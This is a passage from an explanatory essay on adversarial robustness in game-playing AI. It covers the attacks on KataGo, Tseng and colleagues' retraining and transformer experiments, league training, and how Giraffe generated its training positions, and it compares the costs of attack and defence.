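Comparing Stockfish with KataGo therefore changes both the game and the type of search. A fairer test would be to train adversaries against Leela and KataGo with the same number of visits per move and similar amounts of training. If Leela resisted its adversaries much better, the difference would be more likely to come from chess itself. No such comparison seems to exist.

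### How hard anyone has tried

A brief search found no adversarial policy trained against a full-strength chess engine. This is weak evidence that none exists, and even weaker evidence that none could succeed. Go programs also beat almost everyone before the attack on KataGo exposed the weakness.

Chess engines are constantly tested in practice, since they play each other in long tournaments and people use them every day to check their games. A simple trick that made Stockfish lose its queen from normal positions would probably be known by now. But tournament engines are designed to play well in general, so they are unlikely to spend fifty moves building a strange position that works against only one opponent.

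The published effort in chess is small compared with that in Go. Fluri and colleagues' tests of Leela took the equivalent of 73.5 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues used about thirty times as many graphics-processor days to train the final adversary against KataGo, though the comparison is rough because the processors were of different types. The chess tests were also designed to compare evaluations, not to train an opponent to win games.

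An attack on a chess engine would also have to overcome draws. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, the engine's exploitability is at least the adversary's win rate minus its loss rate. An adversary that wins 30% of its games, draws 50% and loses 20% shows an exploitability of at least 0.1, even though it fails to win most of the time. To find out whether it was exploiting unsound sacrifices, a researcher would then have to check the games it won with a longer search, to see whether the engine gave up material before its position was lost or only afterwards.

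## Which defences have been tested, and how well do they hold?

Retraining a program on its mistakes usually stops the attack that exposed them. But in the published tests on Go, newly trained opponents still won a large share of their games against every defended program, often with a small variation on the old attack. A false rule about queen sacrifices should be easier to correct, because a programmer can produce the missing games without waiting for an opponent to find the fault.

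### Starting games from lopsided positions

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) describes a chess engine of the same name that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Lai wanted training positions that resembled real games but also included very unequal ones. Good players seldom reach such positions, but an engine's search meets them constantly because it has to examine bad moves to reject them.

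1. Take 5 million positions at random from a database of games between computers.
2. Play one random legal move in each position.
3. Let Giraffe play both sides for the next 12 moves, searching before each one.
4. Adjust the network so that its first evaluation better predicts the later ones.

The random move at the start of each Giraffe training game produces examples of blunders being punished, which master games rarely show. Suppose that 5 of the 35 legal moves in a typical position put the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing. About one training game in seven would then begin with a lost queen. In the invented record of grandmaster games, players gave up the queen unsoundly in only 50 of 100,000 positions. The grandmaster would also have resigned soon afterwards, whereas Giraffe plays on, so its games can show the advantage of having the extra queen.

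Giraffe learns from how its evaluation changes during the 12 moves. The error for the starting position is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{11} 0.7^m\, d_m,$$

where $d_m$ is the change in the evaluation after $m$ moves. Suppose the network wrongly gives a side without its queen an evaluation of 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the evaluation drops to −0.5 after three moves. The drop contributes $0.343 \times (-0.9)$, or about −0.31, so training lowers the first evaluation. If the same drop comes after eleven moves, it contributes only −0.02. A slow refutation therefore teaches the network little at first, although the correction can spread backwards over many games, as it did in NeuroChess.

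Giraffe's score on a test of 1,500 strategic positions rose from about 6,000 to 9,500 out of 15,000 during training, and the finished engine played at about the level of an international master. The method can therefore produce a good evaluation, but these results don't show how much the random moves contributed, because Lai reports no comparison with a version trained without them and the test positions avoid deep tactics. Giraffe also started with basic piece values, so training never had to correct a preference for giving up the queen.

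Lai mentions that the makers of Falcon, an earlier engine, got unequal positions more simply. They took one position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games and made it White's turn in all of them. If White had just captured a piece and Black was about to recapture, this change leaves White a piece ahead.

Stockfish's scores for every legal move also fill the gap in the record, but they require a stronger engine as a teacher. Giraffe's method needs only the rules and a modest search, but its one random move doesn't take the game far from normal play. A random move can lose a queen, but it will almost never produce a large ring of stones in Go, which takes many deliberate moves. Including positions like that in training requires an opponent that looks for them.

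### Opponents that train only to exploit

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, against such opponents. The method, called league training, uses three types of player.

- The main agent learns to beat everyone in the league, including older versions of itself.
- A main exploiter trains only to beat the main agent.
- A league exploiter looks for weaknesses that the league as a whole has in common.

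League training resembles the population training of Lanctot and colleagues, but it trains some players, called exploiters, specifically to find faults. The exploiters don't have to play well in general. If the main agent starts giving up its queen for nothing, a main exploiter gains by learning to take it, and the main agent then loses games until it stops. In ordinary self-play, the opponent may also misjudge the sacrifice as sound.

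A chapter of Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, compares a league with other training methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*. The chapter is based on a 2024 paper, so its measurements are older than the thesis. The simplest two-player method let both players learn at once, and a variant made one of them learn more slowly. In fictitious self-play, each player trained against a mixture of all the opponent's past policies. The remaining methods were population training and a small league, which had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side of the screen.

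Ding then froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained a new opponent against it until that opponent stopped improving. The table shows how often the new opponent won, averaged over three runs. The first number in each pair is for policies that play on the left, and the second is for those that play on the right.

| Training method | Rating | Trained exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in computer opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
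| Two learners | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners, one slower | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Population training | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

Most of the policies trained against a learning opponent were slightly harder to exploit than the one trained only against the built-in opponent. But the exploiter won at least 88% of the time against all of them, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On the left, the league's policy was rated 600 points above the policy from two simple learners, which would normally mean winning about 97% of their games. Yet the exploiter's win rate was only two percentage points lower against the league's policy than against the weaker one.

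People could beat the trained policies too. They won fairly consistently by defending and using low kicks at the right moment.

This is a limited test of league training, partly because the league's players trained for more than 600 million steps on each side and the two simple learners for about 46 million. The policies were also not especially strong. On the right, the game's own computer opponent was rated 1541, higher than any of them. A larger league might do better, but these results give little reason to assume that training with exploiters will leave no weaknesses for a new exploiter to find.

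### Retraining KataGo on ring positions

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests three ways of defending superhuman Go programs against the ring attack. KataGo's developer, David Wu, added the first of these to the program's official training in December 2022.

Wu wrote a set of positions based on the attack and had KataGo begin 0.08% of its self-play games from them. In these games one side can capture a ring of stones, so the search can find the capture and the network can learn from the result what the ring was worth. He later added other ring positions that Go players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The DAgger training method also uses situations that a program's own mistakes lead to, but an expert supplies the right moves.

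The retrained KataGo held up well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a version from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues continued the tests with later versions. Every adversary in the table used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
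| May 2023 | First retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift adversary | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift adversary | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 75% |
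| May 2024 | Third retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the second ring adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the two adversaries almost never won. Tseng and colleagues then trained the first retrained adversary further, against the May 2024 version. It learned to build a larger, more elongated ring and won most of its games again. The extra training took 293 V100 days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that version of KataGo. Including all the adversary's earlier training, the total was 9%.

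The gift adversary's attack uses no ring and is the closest parallel in these experiments to the queen story. It leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but the adversary arranges the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids. A group of the adversary's stones that was effectively captured then survives, and KataGo's position collapses.

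The sacrifice would not benefit KataGo even without superko. The network had also trained with the rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. A human player would connect the two stones to the rest of the group and keep them.

A superhuman program can make an unsound sacrifice, although this one happens only after an opponent has prepared the position. The attack also weakens quickly when KataGo searches more. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, which suggests that training on ring positions did not cause the mistake. The ring positions contained nothing about this separate weakness, so training on them left it in place.

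### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A program can also train directly against its attacker, without waiting for people to collect positions. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo of June 2022 and the original ring adversary. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, then froze the new KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

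During the defence half of a round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so about 10% of the training data came from games against the adversary.

With 256 visits per move, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. It also kept its resistance to earlier adversaries, because their games remained in the training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents played badly in every other respect.

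The ninth adversary, trained against the final KataGo, still won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 42% when it used 65,536, though the adversary had never trained against more than 512. It attacked with another ring, around a very small group of stones. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries had changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person.

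An adversary descended from eight earlier ones might have learned something about KataGo's defences that a new attacker had not. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against the final version without using any of the intermediate ones. One started from an early form of the original adversary that had not yet discovered ring attacks, and it still found one.

| Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
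|---|---|---|
| Started before rings were discovered | 81% | 4% |
| Started from the original ring adversary | 91% | 5% |

The first adversary's attack ends with KataGo making a mistake that a beginner could avoid. KataGo's ring is held together partly by pairs of stones with a gap between them. The adversary threatens to cut through one of the gaps, and KataGo fills it. This uses up the ring's last liberty, so the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of several available adversary stones.

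Both adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but the extra visits were not the main reason they won. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of these two adversaries and the gift adversary to 64 visits, the three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. With no search at all, they won 13% to 29%.

The sharp fall at 4,096 visits is better evidence that the defence helped, because the original adversary had quickly become effective against the undefended KataGo at that level, while the new ones stopped improving. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight also did poorly against the versions they trained on, which made those versions look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all three versions, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got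 stuck refining a weak attack instead of finding a better one.

### Changing the network's design

Extra examples won't help enough if the network's design makes rings hard to recognise. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it across the board layer by layer. Wu suggested that this design might cause the ring mistake.

Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch through self-play, using 563 days of V100 GPU time. They estimated that it played close to the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move, and at 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals.

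The ring attack also worked on the transformer. The original adversary, which loses to human beginners and had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After a further 409 V100 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% of games against it when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not appear to fade as the program got stronger. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for comparison, and it developed the same weakness. They conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely one.

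Their transformer had only 16 layers, so a much deeper one might still learn to judge rings correctly. However, the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, and Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11-by-11 board that it misjudged at 512 visits. This suggests that depth isn't the main problem, because the network has less distance to cover on a smaller board. They also cite another team's network that combined transformer and convolutional designs. It resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was not immune.

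### What the defences cost

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to beat known adversaries took 282 V100 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who wants to train against many different attacks therefore has to use most of the computation to find them. An outside attacker needs to find only one that the developer missed, and can start from an adversary that someone else has published.

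The nine rounds also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. The undefended version won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits. That is a loss of about 107 rating points, though the defended program is still far stronger than any human. Wu used a much smaller share of ring positions in KataGo's official training, and the program kept getting stronger, but that training also included a lot of ordinary self-play and a new network design.

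Replacing the network with a transformer reduced playing strength more and did not remove the weakness. The transformer needed about 32,768 visits to approach the best human players, whereas the December 2023 KataGo passed them at 64. Much of this gap comes from the transformer's far shorter training, but a small convolutional network also learned faster than a small transformer when the two were trained in a similar way.

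More search during play requires no retraining, but each move takes longer. With 16 times as much search per move (65,536 visits instead of 4,096), the third retrained ring adversary still won 56% of games, down from 75%. Tseng and colleagues found that the same increase in search helped a program less against the strongest adversaries than against a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount.

### Were the defences too small, or did they teach the wrong thing?

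KataGo learned to beat every fixed adversary it trained on, so training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually cover all the important ones. Both experiments were limited. Wu used ring positions in well under 1% of KataGo's games, and the other experiment stopped after nine rounds because it ran out of computing resources.

Some details support this. The second retrained ring adversary built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, which suggests that KataGo's training had left the adversary fewer ways to win. KataGo also learned to resist that adversary faster than it had the original one. The two extra adversaries in the nine-round experiment almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

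The less optimistic reading is that KataGo learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring unsafe. It had seen thousands of games with rings and still lost when an attacker varied their size or contents, whereas a person who understands one of these attacks can defend against the others. If each new shape needs its own examples, an attacker can keep making small changes, and the developer has to find each one and retrain on it.

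At the scale tested so far, the evidence favours the second reading. The third retrained adversary got around more than a year of ring training with less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo. But this doesn't show that a larger defensive effort would fail, and Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that the KataGo project began to release in May 2024.

Proposed defences include finding attacks with less computation, so that KataGo can train against a wider range of them, and using population-based methods, which might discover rings without being shown them. The program could also keep learning while it is under attack, so that an adversary can't repeat a winning trick indefinitely.

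To separate the two readings more directly, researchers could sort ring positions by the shape of the stones inside, train copies of KataGo on 10, 100 and 1,000 shapes, and test each copy on shapes that none of them had seen. If the defences were merely too small, mistakes on the unseen shapes should become rare as the number of training shapes grows. If KataGo is only memorising cases, it should improve on the shapes it trained on but keep making mistakes on the others.
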